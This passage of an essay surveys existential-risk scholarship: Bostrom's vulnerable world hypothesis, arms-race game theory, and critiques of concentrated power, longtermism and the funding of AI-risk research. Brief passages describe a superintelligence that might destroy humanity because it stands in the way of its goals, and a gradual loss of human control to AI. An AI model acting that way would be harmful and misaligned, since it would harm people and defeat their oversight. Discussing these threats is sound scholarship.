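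Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases where even a well-coordinated humanity would have gone ahead, so a united world would be exposed to it too. It is the kind of failure of foresight that worried Jonas. The other three types depend on division, and a race can turn an accident into one of them. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 percent and needed ten more years to settle the question, their leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first.

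### Four ways to make the world stable

Bostrom lists four ways to keep a vulnerable world from disaster: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

He rejects a general halt to invention because it would require stopping inventive activity almost everywhere, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. But he favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution where attack keeps its advantage over defence.

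The value of changing motives depends on how many people have to change. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. If nukes were easy to make, Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Halving the number of willing attackers is a small change compared with the uncertainty about how many attackers devastation would require. That number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive.

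Bostrom therefore focuses mainly on policing and global governance. Policing could stop a lone bomber, but only an authority able to bind states could stop a government from launching its missiles. Guarding against a pathogen that one person could release would require both, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom concludes that the two together could stabilise most vulnerabilities. He acknowledges that they could also make tyranny easier, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

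### The people behind the tools

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) objected that researchers had studied dangerous tools in detail and almost ignored the agents who might use them. A tool cannot destroy the world until an agent uses it, whether through "error or terror". Torres imagines two worlds, one with many technologies that could wipe out its peaceable, compassionate inhabitants, and another with a single such technology and a warlike population. The second world is more likely to destroy itself, though anyone who counted only the technologies would call the first more dangerous.

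Torres distinguishes five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

- A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would count as an agent because it would make its own decisions, and it might destroy humanity merely for being in the way of its goals.
- Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances, like some school shooters.
- Ecoterrorists want to save nature from humanity or from industry. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society.
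- Some religious terrorists believe they are taking part in the end of the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
- Rogue states usually want to survive, but one of them could impose a permanent tyranny on the world.

A person who set out to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres knows of no notable group that has combined the two. This is some comfort about extinction, but less about devastation in Bostrom's sense, which requires only 15 percent of humanity to die. Torres also thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would want to cause one. At the US Centers for Disease Control, for example, a laboratory accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Police who looked only for bad intentions would miss such accidents.

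The number of people with such intentions can also change. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but if he is right about its direction, harsh policing could create some of the people it is meant to catch.

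### The security dilemma as a game

States rarely want to destroy the world, so the argument depends on their incentives. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. This can happen even if neither side wants war. A government that builds missiles to deter an attack cannot prove that it will never use them to attack first, so its neighbours have to plan for that possibility.

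A simple game shows how this can trap both sides. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race to develop a dangerous weapon or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel out. Each state that races also adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which both states would lose 100 each, which adds 5 to each state's expected loss. In the table, A's result comes first.

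| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −15 | −10, −10 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −15 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get −10, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could be similar, because the leading developer would have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

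The trap depends on how much risk each racer adds. If it were more than 10 percent, a racer's own expected loss would exceed the gain of 10, and a self-interested government would hold back without a treaty. It would do so only if it estimated the risk correctly. If the true figure is 15 percent but both governments believe it is 5, they race, and each has an expected loss of 30. In that case poor foresight and division together cause the disaster, and correcting either one would prevent it.

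In another version of the game, states race only out of fear. Suppose a state that races alone gains only 4, while its rival still loses 10. A government that trusted its rival would now hold back, since racing would leave it at −1. But if the rival races, holding back still leaves the government at −15, compared with −10 if it races too. Racing therefore becomes the better choice once a government thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival is racing. Inspections can solve this version, because each side wants to hold back once it is sure the other will. The original game would also need penalties or rewards, because racing there is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to hold back.

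Repetition is one source of penalties. If the two states play the original game every year, can see each other's moves, and will each race forever once the other has raced, a state that breaks the agreement gains 5 once and loses 10 in every later year. Holding back is then the better choice for any government that gives next year at least a third of the weight it gives this year, so rivals can restrain themselves without a world government. The threat of retaliation fails if a state can race in secret, or if winning once ends the contest, as a safe first strike would.

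### States that cannot protect their people

Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, argued that bombers and nuclear weapons had undermined the territorial state. People had accepted it as the basic political unit largely because it could protect them. Its fortresses and armies formed a hard shell that an enemy had to break before reaching the people inside. Bombers could fly over the shell, and with nuclear weapons an enemy could destroy a country without first defeating its army. More weapons might still deter an attack, but they could not restore the old protection. Herz recognised that a nuclear stalemate might rule out major war, but he doubted that anyone could rely on it.

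Van Munster and Sylvest group Herz with Anders, Bertrand Russell and the writer Lewis Mumford as "nuclear realists", who saw sooner than most of their contemporaries what the nuclear revolution implied. In *John H. Herz*, Stirk contrasts Herz's sense that states and the international order are fragile with the American realists' emphasis on their durability. The American realists were right about durability. In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz took back some of his earlier ideas, after decolonisation had created dozens of new states. People evidently want more from a state than protection against bombs. Herz's point about protection has held up better than his forecast, because even now no government can reliably stop a large missile attack.

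Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, places nuclear weapons in a longer history. In *Bounding Power*, according to the publisher's summary, he argues that people must avoid both anarchy and hierarchy to be secure, and that technological change has enlarged the space within which they must do so. Two kingdoms a month's march apart could manage without a common authority because neither could quickly do the other much harm. Missiles now cross oceans in about half an hour, so the same reasoning applies to the whole planet. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney called this condition "violence interdependence" and expected it to lead either to a catastrophic war or to some form of authoritative world government.

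Deudney also thinks that nuclear weapons block the usual way of bringing separate groups under one government. In the past, states formed when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbours, or when several groups united against an outside threat. Actors can now destroy one another more easily but find it much harder to conquer one another, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. He therefore hopes for binding mutual restraints rather than a world state. He once believed that the use of nuclear weapons would shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he feared that it might start a long period of arms racing and further nuclear use.

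Most nuclear strategists reject the conclusion that anarchy has to end. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, divides them into a "repair" school, which treats nuclear weapons as one more military innovation, and a "reform" school, which relies on deterrence and tries to stabilise it through diplomacy and arms control. The reformers have the stronger case. The weapons that make anarchy dangerous also make a major war suicidal, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Deudney's point about conquest also supports the reformers, because a war that cannot win territory lacks one of the oldest motives for fighting. But deterrence has to withstand accidents and misjudgements for as long as the weapons exist, and it does little to restrain a group with no territory to lose. A divided world has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years,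 but this does not show that the arrangement is safe, and scholars still dispute how much of the record was luck.

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, drew a different lesson and proposed that security policy should protect humankind rather than the state. Under this "existential security", governments and global institutions would use mutual restraint and resilience to protect humankind from dangers of its own making over many generations. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears called humanity's capacity for self-destruction a material "revolution" that overturns established ideas about security and survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with the first explicit account of security in existential risk research. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, has since applied the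 framework to nuclear weapons.

In the game, a government that counted losses on both sides would add up the two results in each cell. If its rival held back, racing would score −10 (5 − 15) and restraint 0. If its rival raced, racing would score −20 and restraint −10, so restraint would be the better choice in either case. But a government that adopted Sears's standard while its rival kept to national security would end up with −15 for its own people. His framework describes what governments would do if they all cared about humanity, but it does not explain why the first government should take that risk.

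### Whether invention is a lottery

The urn makes disaster look almost inevitable. If each major invention had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, there would be about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of drawing at least one black ball in a thousand inventions, and that chance would keep rising with further inventions.

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects that engineers do not draw inventions at random. They develop, test and improve each technology in explainable steps, usually starting from neighbouring technologies. Researchers could therefore map the "tech tree", the network of inventions that lead to one another, and find the dangerous branches in advance. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about restricting technology to a driver giving up on a broken car because he doesn't know what its thousands of parts do, when a good mechanic could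 repair it with only a rough map of how they fit together.

Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He suggested that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, or strings that pull out other balls with them, and he admitted that differential technological development makes little sense without such clues. The physicist Michael Nielsen also doubts that dangerous inventions arrive by chance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that new weapons usually come from people who know where to look because they understand more. This makes the lottery a poor model, but it doesn't make the world safer, because a person who wanted a black ball could search for one. A published map of the dangerous branches of technology would help that person, which is the same problem Szilard faced.

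Ćirković puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such a map is impossible, citing experts who wrongly declared that some technology could never work. But their mistakes are also a reason to distrust the map, because they underestimated what people would soon be able to do. The designers of Castle Bravo misjudged even the technology they were working on. Mapping could still be useful in fields that researchers understand well, and it would make targeted restrictions more likely to work than Bostrom allows. The objection does not refute the hypothesis, which, as worded, requires only that development continues and eventually reaches dangerous capabilities, by luck or by design.

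### Attack and defence

Another premise is that destruction will at some point become easier than protection. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that things are moving that way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage, whether with guns, germs, poison or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons on an index of lethality. On that index, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

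These are good reasons to doubt that individuals are growing steadily deadlier, but they are weaker evidence against a sudden jump caused by a new discovery. No record of explosions before 1945 would have led anyone to expect the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, then the most senior American military officer and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, predicted that the bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives." Hanson's point also applies only to small groups. Sandberg found that the lethality of the deadliest weapons, which states own, had risen faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb.

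Defence can improve too. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection, so the hypothesis requires only that attack stay ahead long enough for devastation to happen. Nielsen adds that how dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage in a city with fire engines and building codes, and a pathogen's effect depends on its hosts' immune systems. It is therefore hard to say in general whether attack or defence will win, and the answer is likely to differ between fields. A lead for defence in computer security, for example, would not help against a new biological virus.

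Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. Bostrom describes unlikely disasters that stronger government might prevent, but others can describe unlikely disasters that it might cause, and the two sets are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom would reply that he offers one consideration among several and does not claim to settle the matter. That is a fair defence, but it means that his paper alone is not a case for surveillance or world government.

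### Testing a claim about the unknown

Experience can never refute a claim about *some* future technology, because a black ball could still come after any number of harmless inventions. The words "sufficiently exits" also make the claim hard to test. If a dangerous technology arrived and no devastation followed, a defender could always say that the world must have sufficiently exited the semi-anarchic condition. To rule out that excuse, someone would have to specify in advance how much policing and governance is sufficient.

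Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, but thinks evidence can make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the two as ends of a range and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without arguing for it.

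Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show how little a good safety record can prove. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. Once they learn enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, they could light the sand. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. Until then, the planet's scientists would have had excellent evidence that their world was friendly. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only needs to be conceivable.

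Extinction would leave nobody to record it, but devastation as Bostrom defines it could leave more than six billion survivors, who would remember it. The fact that no invention has yet done so much damage is therefore evidence against the view that black balls are common, though it is much weaker evidence that there are none.

The hypothesis also does not specify when the first black ball would be drawn. If it were ten thousand years away, nobody would have a reason to reorganise governments now. Bostrom answers that strong institutions take years or decades to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. This is a good argument for preparing early where specific evidence already points to danger, such as in the handling of deadly pathogens. There he recommends modest steps like background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of materials. The argument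 is much weaker as a case for giving governments sweeping new powers against a technology nobody can yet describe.

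## The view that concentrated power creates the danger

Some critics argue that particular ministries, laboratories and companies built the bombs and drilled the oil wells, and that most people had no say. They object to holding responsible either mankind, whose failure of imagination Anders wrote about, or the world, which Bostrom described as too divided to control its technology. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, which he calls "secretive, unchecked, power" in a BBC essay quoted by CSER.

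On this view, people may knowingly endanger the world, even without a dangerous rival, when they receive the benefits and others bear most of the harm. Suppose the owners of a company can earn $10 billion from a technology that has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the project is a bad bet for the world as a whole. But if the owners would bear only a thousandth of the damage, their own expected loss is $100 million, and they can expect to gain $9.9 billion by going ahead. They will do so unless the people who would bear the rest of the damage can stop them, which secrecy and political influence make harder.

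### Who burned the coal

The word "Anthropocene" drew early criticism because *anthropos* is Greek for "human being". In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) criticised the common explanation that people burn fossil fuels because of evolved human traits, notably the ability to handle fire. They argued that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They also thought this explanation discouraged action, which is plausible because people cannot change an evolved trait through politics.

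A case from the early Industrial Revolution supports this view. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that water mills were then more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Early capitalists adopted steam anyway because they could put an engine in a town, where many desperate people needed work. On this account, a small class of employers chose coal for the advantage it gave them over their workers. Emissions have been unequal ever since. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population but has released roughly a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1750.

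The historian Jason Moore places the origin earlier and blames an economic system. *The Capitalocene, Part I* (Moore, 2017) proposes the "Capitalocene", or age of capital, which began around 1450 with the conquest of the Americas and new kinds of farming in England and the Netherlands. Moore argues that people then began to transform landscapes on a scale unmatched since the rise of agriculture and the first cities. Steam power accelerated the change, but it followed patterns of power and profit that were already centuries old. Moore sees blaming the whole species as an old trick in which "the rich and powerful create problems for all of us" and then spread the guilt. He is criticizing the popular story of the Anthropocene, and according to *Name the System*, the geological Anthropocene remains a useful formal concept for scientists.

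Moore is less clear about whom to stop. In *Capitalocene*, an interview with theAnalysis.news, he said that the people responsible for the climate crisis "have names and addresses" and should lose their property. Yet his essay says capitalism operates relatively independently of any firm, empire or even class. If so, new owners under the same pressures would probably behave much like the old ones.

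### Hamilton's answer

In *Thinking the Anthropocene #1 Towards a new anthropocentrism*, Hamilton (2026), an Australian writer on ethics and climate, accepts that "which humans?" is a legitimate question but argues that the critics have misread the concept. He describes the Anthropocene as a shift in how the Earth system works as a whole, which became visible only after the Second World War and has changed the planet for everyone, whoever is to blame. He also turns the charge of making excuses against those who choose an early starting date. He says that dating the Anthropocene from the first farms or the invasion of the Americas makes climate change look like humans doing what they have always done, and draws attention away from fossil-fuelled industry. This criticism is fair to archaeologists who start with farming, but less fair to Moore, who blames capitalism from the beginning.

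In his second post, *Thinking the Anthropocene #2 Tragedy and politics*, Hamilton says he thinks "Industrialocene" is a more accurate name than "Capitalocene" because the Soviet Union emitted more per unit of GDP than the United States did. That measure partly reflects how inefficient the Soviet economy was, but the example does show that heavy pollution doesn't require private owners. It doesn't refute the broader argument that concentrated power creates the danger, because a few party leaders set Soviet industrial policy.

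Hamilton proposes using two timescales. It makes sense to speak of humanity in geological time, but the relevant actors are classes, nations and economic systems in historical time, where people can still limit the warming. He adds that those who caused the problem may no longer be able to solve it. China became the largest emitter in 2006, and its annual emissions now substantially exceed those of the United States, the European Union and Japan combined. No one can change past emissions, so decisions in Beijing now matter more than decisions in Washington. The power behind the danger therefore lies with those who make the decisions now, who may not be the heirs of those who made them in 1850.

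In the World Economic Forum's *Why does the Anthropocene make democrats nervous?*, the political scientist Robyn Eckersley agrees with Malm and Hornborg that the causes are social, but she keeps the word "Anthropocene" because it presents people as inhabitants of one planet. In her view, this gives people grounds to demand that governments and companies justify the risks they impose on foreigners and later generations, who have no vote.

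### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp, who worked at CSER, asked the same question about their own field, the study of existential risk. They wanted to know who decides, and for whom. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. They presented this approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that individual writers fit to different degrees. It combines three ethical assumptions, which are transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

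Together these assumptions imply that a technologically mature civilisation could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. Hamilton's third post, *Thinking the Anthropocene #3 The hallucination of modernity*, compares longtermism to a theodicy, a religious argument that present evils serve a greater good.

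Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. Neither survey shows what the world's population thinks, and Cremer and Kemp say that researchers should find out. They concede that an unusual belief may be true, but they argue that a small minority should not use its own moral theory to decide which risks everyone else will run.

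They also criticise the field's methods. If an existential catastrophe is defined as a "drastic" loss of potential, the definition must specify how large the loss has to be and how likely it is to be permanent, or two researchers will classify the same event differently. They argue that the field concentrates on hazards, neglects vulnerability and relies on probabilities that nobody can check. Their most relevant criticism here is that the field accepts technological determinism, the belief that technologies arrive more or less by themselves. A researcher who believes this will study how to survive an invention and spend little time on who funds it.

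Cremer and Kemp's main example is AI. Ord considers it the largest risk of the coming century, yet *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe, where Cremer and Kemp would have expected proposals to delay or stop it. They note that existential risk researchers are often willing to stop dangerous biological research, and suspect that these researchers treat AI differently because it is central to the techno-utopian future they want, while experiments on pathogens are not. They admit that the reason could instead be that bans look more feasible in biology.

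Much of the case for preventing extinction survives this critique. Jonas argued for preventing it though he was neither a utilitarian nor a transhumanist, and almost everyone wants to avoid a nuclear winter. Cremer and Kemp agree, and propose separating the study of how people might die out from the ethics of which futures are best. This works well for extinction but is harder for lock-in, because identifying a permanent bad order requires some idea of what makes an order bad.

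### Who pays for the research

Cremer and Kemp (2024) state the charge about interests more bluntly than in the earlier version of their paper, writing that the techno-utopian approach is aligned with "the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk". Their evidence from 2021 is a list of donors. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, began with $10 million from Elon Musk and started a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded CSER. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given more than $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. By December 2021 it had also given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and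 over $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk, although not all the AI money concerned existential risk. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, so they had a financial stake in AI while funding research on its dangers.

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the expert giving it profits from alarm. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so her warning should raise the listener's estimate to 90 percent. An expert who profits from alarm might warn 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise the estimate only to 60 percent. If he would warn equally often in both cases, his warning is not evidence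 for or against the danger, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

Donors have more influence over which subjects people study than over what they conclude. A foundation that never edits a paper can still decide that one danger gets forty researchers and another gets four. Of the roughly $332 million in those three categories, about 60 percent went to AI. But donors don't fully control the results. Cremer and Kemp published their critique while working at two of the institutes they listed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which an investor in AI would be unlikely to want. However, Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, so he may have had a reason to want his rivals to stop.

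### Fear as a source of power

Cremer and Kemp also worry that warnings can trigger a "stomp reflex", in which leaders respond to a threat with emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act's provisions later supported a large surveillance network. Nuclear weapons brought a deeper change, because a war might start within minutes and the country therefore gave the president sole authority to launch them. Elaine Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy".

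Almost any measure can seem proportionate when the threat is human extinction. Bostrom's surveillance proposals trouble Cremer and Kemp for this reason, and because the states, armies and technology companies that would run the surveillance are often the ones creating the hazards. As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp prefer to put such choices before deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers may make disasters deadlier, but governments may also give themselves more of these powers where their ordinary services are weak, and weak services lead to deaths too.

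### The lesson of the Goliaths

Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, extends the argument to all of recorded history. His "Goliaths" are large societies that rest on domination, something close to organised crime. In Futurism's *Rude Awakening* he describes "one group creating a monopoly on resources through the use of violence" over a territory and its people. According to Penguin's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), humans lived in fluid and egalitarian groups for their first 200,000 years. Farming changed this because grain is easy to find and store, and so easy to seize. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* calls such goods "lootable resources". Kemp also points to weapons that one group can monopolise, such as bronze swords, which few people can make, and to land that people cannot easily leave, such as a river valley surrounded by desert.

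The book draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years. In Kemp's account, elites extract more and more from people and land, weakening the society until an outside shock brings it down. In a *Guardian* interview (Carrington 2025, *'Self-termination is most likely'*), he says that wealth inequality rose before the collapse of the Maya lowland cities, Han China and the Western Roman Empire. He also says that collapse often improved the lives of ordinary people, who escaped taxes and domination and went back to farming. After Rome fell, people grew taller and healthier.

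The pattern is striking, but a list of collapses cannot show that inequality caused them. Cremer and Kemp themselves cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that inequality within countries keeps rising until a war, plague, revolution or state collapse reduces it. If inequality is rising in nine out of ten societies at any given time, including those that will survive, it would precede about nine in ten collapses even if it caused none. It would be more useful to compare how often more equal and less equal societies collapsed when they faced similar shocks.

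The taller skeletons from after Rome's fall also have more than one explanation. When a population shrinks, each survivor has more land. Wages in England rose after the Black Death even though kings and landlords stayed in power. Average height leaves out the people who died in the collapse.

Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be a liberation. Penguin summarises his view that everyone now lives in a single global Goliath, so fast and interconnected that its fall would probably be worldwide. He therefore uses the past as a guide to why societies fall but not to what happens afterwards. He has good reason to expect a different aftermath, because a Roman peasant could live off a nearby field, while most people in a modern city could not, and because a modern collapse could leave nuclear warheads behind. But modern societies also differ in ways that make the past a weaker guide to why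 they might fall. Many tax the rich to pay for hospitals and pensions, and their citizens can vote a government out. None of the 440 cases in the database was a global economy, so it offers no direct test of one. In a review, *'Goliath's Curse'*, Otchere (2026) accepts the historical importance of the Goliaths but calls Kemp's account of the state debatable and complains that he offers no way forward.

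### Voters, cults and competition

Kemp told Carrington that small groups, not human nature, produce the great threats. Arms races are a hard case for this view because whole electorates sometimes want them. In 1909 the British government planned to start with four new battleships, but crowds demanded eight with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In May 1998 India's elected government tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan's elected government followed 17 days later, and people in both countries celebrated. Elected and military governments both have a reason to arm when they fear a neighbour.

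In partial reply, Cremer and Kemp cite surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons, and research suggesting that democracies make war less likely. Even democracies also made their first nuclear decisions in great secrecy. Most members of the US Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, and in January 1947 a small committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb without telling the full cabinet. Concentrated power therefore explains well how these weapons came to exist, but less well why they still do, because voters in several nuclear-armed democracies have had decades to elect governments that would give them up.

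Small groups outside the elite, such as Aum Shinrikyo, can be dangerous too. When a technology becomes cheap, spreading power more widely also gives more people the ability to attack. Defenders of Kemp's view can reply that outsiders often depend on what states have developed. The FBI concluded, for example, that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. But this reply weakens as the necessary skills and equipment spread beyond governments.

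Another reason to doubt this view is that competition could create the danger even without concentrated power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might permanently lose control of their economies, states and cultures without anyone planning it. In this scenario, companies and governments replace people with AI because it works better, and those that refuse lose out to those that don't. Concentrated power is mostly a result of this process. Companies grow rich from AI and then use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, which makes them richer still. Breaking each company into ten smaller ones might reduce its political influence, but the smaller companies would be under the same pressure to replace people.

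### Companies that warn about their own products

In October 2026, writers with very different politics applied this view to AI companies. Joel Kotkin, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), accuses "tech oligarchs" of using AI to consolidate their economic and political power. The novelist Arundhati Roy sees AI as the final destination of capitalism, and in *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026) she describes its owners as merging corporate power with the state.

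These companies are unusual because they warn about what they sell. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades denying that their products did harm, so the profit motive alone does not explain why a company would advertise a danger. Duncan (2026) argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. A licensing rule that only large companies could afford to follow would have that effect. Duncan, a software engineer, worries about this exclusion and about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, but not about a rogue superintelligence. He insists that "a reference check is not an ad hominem", which is right as long as the check only changes how much weight a warning gets.

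*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about the distant future can attract investment for years because they are nearly impossible to check now. It adds that talk of saving humanity makes a risky investment look like an ethical duty and private companies look like the proper guardians of the future. The paper doubted that AI able to perform all human intellectual tasks was technically feasible, and progress since then has badly weakened that part of the argument. The point about guardianship doesn't depend on that doubt, and if anything, who controls AI systems matters more as they become more capable.

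Duncan accuses the companies of exaggerating the danger of a rogue machine, but the computer scientist Cal Newport makes almost the opposite accusation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he takes one hazard seriously: AI agents that have powerful tools and few safety checks, and that run for days without supervision. He accuses companies like Anthropic of creating this danger by rushing recklessly ahead with them. Both accusations could be true of the same company, but only if they concern different dangers.

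The history of the fear of AI suggests that companies did not invent it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might one day take control, long before anyone could make money by saying so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The case that AI is dangerous therefore does not rest on the word of people who sell it, though neither example proves that the danger is real.

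Even if a company's warning about a technology is true, that does not entitle the company to build it. Its owners would collect most of the profit while everyone shared the risk, as in the $10 billion example. AI companies commonly argue in their defense that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway. That may be true, but AI companies have as strong an interest in believing it as tobacco companies had in doubting that cigarettes caused cancer.

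## The view that fragile systems turn shocks into catastrophes

Anders, Bostrom and Kemp disagree about who endangers the world, but most of the dangers they discuss involve a decisive moment, such as a missile launch or the release of a pathogen. Kemp's ancient empires are an exception, because they weakened for generations before a shock brought them down. Some researchers think a modern catastrophe could happen the same way, and that looking for single lethal events misses most of the danger.

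### Boring apocalypses

Three legal scholars, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, accept that some hazards could end humanity on their own, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. But they argue that a catastrophe doesn't need a hazard of that size. They write the risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Most researchers look for an existential hazard. Liu and his co-authors point out that an ordinary hazard, or a series of small ones, could also cause an existential catastrophe if vulnerability or exposure were high enough. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't produce a number, but it does show that an increase in one factor can cancel a reduction in another.

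They sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how far people are responsible for them, using the lawyer's distinctions between omission, negligence and intention:

| Class | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (part of being human on Earth) | Bodies need food, water and air almost without a break | Supervolcanoes and asteroids can strike the only planet people live on |
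| Passive vulnerability (omission); indirect exposure | Governments have not invested in foods that could be produced without sunlight | Industry changes the climate that farming depends on |
| Active vulnerability (negligence); direct exposure | Centralised, uniform power grids could fail together in a solar storm | People clear forests for farms and cities |
| Intentional | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors | States keep nuclear weapons in order to deter one another |

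The classes help to identify what law and policy can change. A parliament cannot abolish the biological need for food, but it can pay for food reserves or change the rules for launching missiles. The scheme works less well for exposure, because both direct and indirect exposure come from arrangements made for other purposes. It is hard to see why deforestation should count as direct and climate change as indirect.

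Liu and colleagues also warn that fighting only the hazards can leave a society weaker. A simple technical fix lets a government appear to have dealt with a problem, so harder reforms never happen and the safety is only "symbolic". The fix can also create a new weakness. AI-assisted surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictator find opponents, or help a state find a rival's hidden nuclear forces, making a first strike more tempting.

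The worry about symbolic safety is a guess about how politicians behave, and success can have the opposite effect. For example, the smallpox eradication campaign left behind trained staff and methods that later vaccination programmes used. The worry about new weaknesses is stronger because it depends on how a particular fix works, which people can examine before adopting it.

### How crises feed one another

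The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s for problems so entangled that no single one is the most important. The term became fashionable around the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2023, and critics dismissed it as a buzzword. The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and two colleagues replied that the idea could motivate urgent research into how global crises interact.

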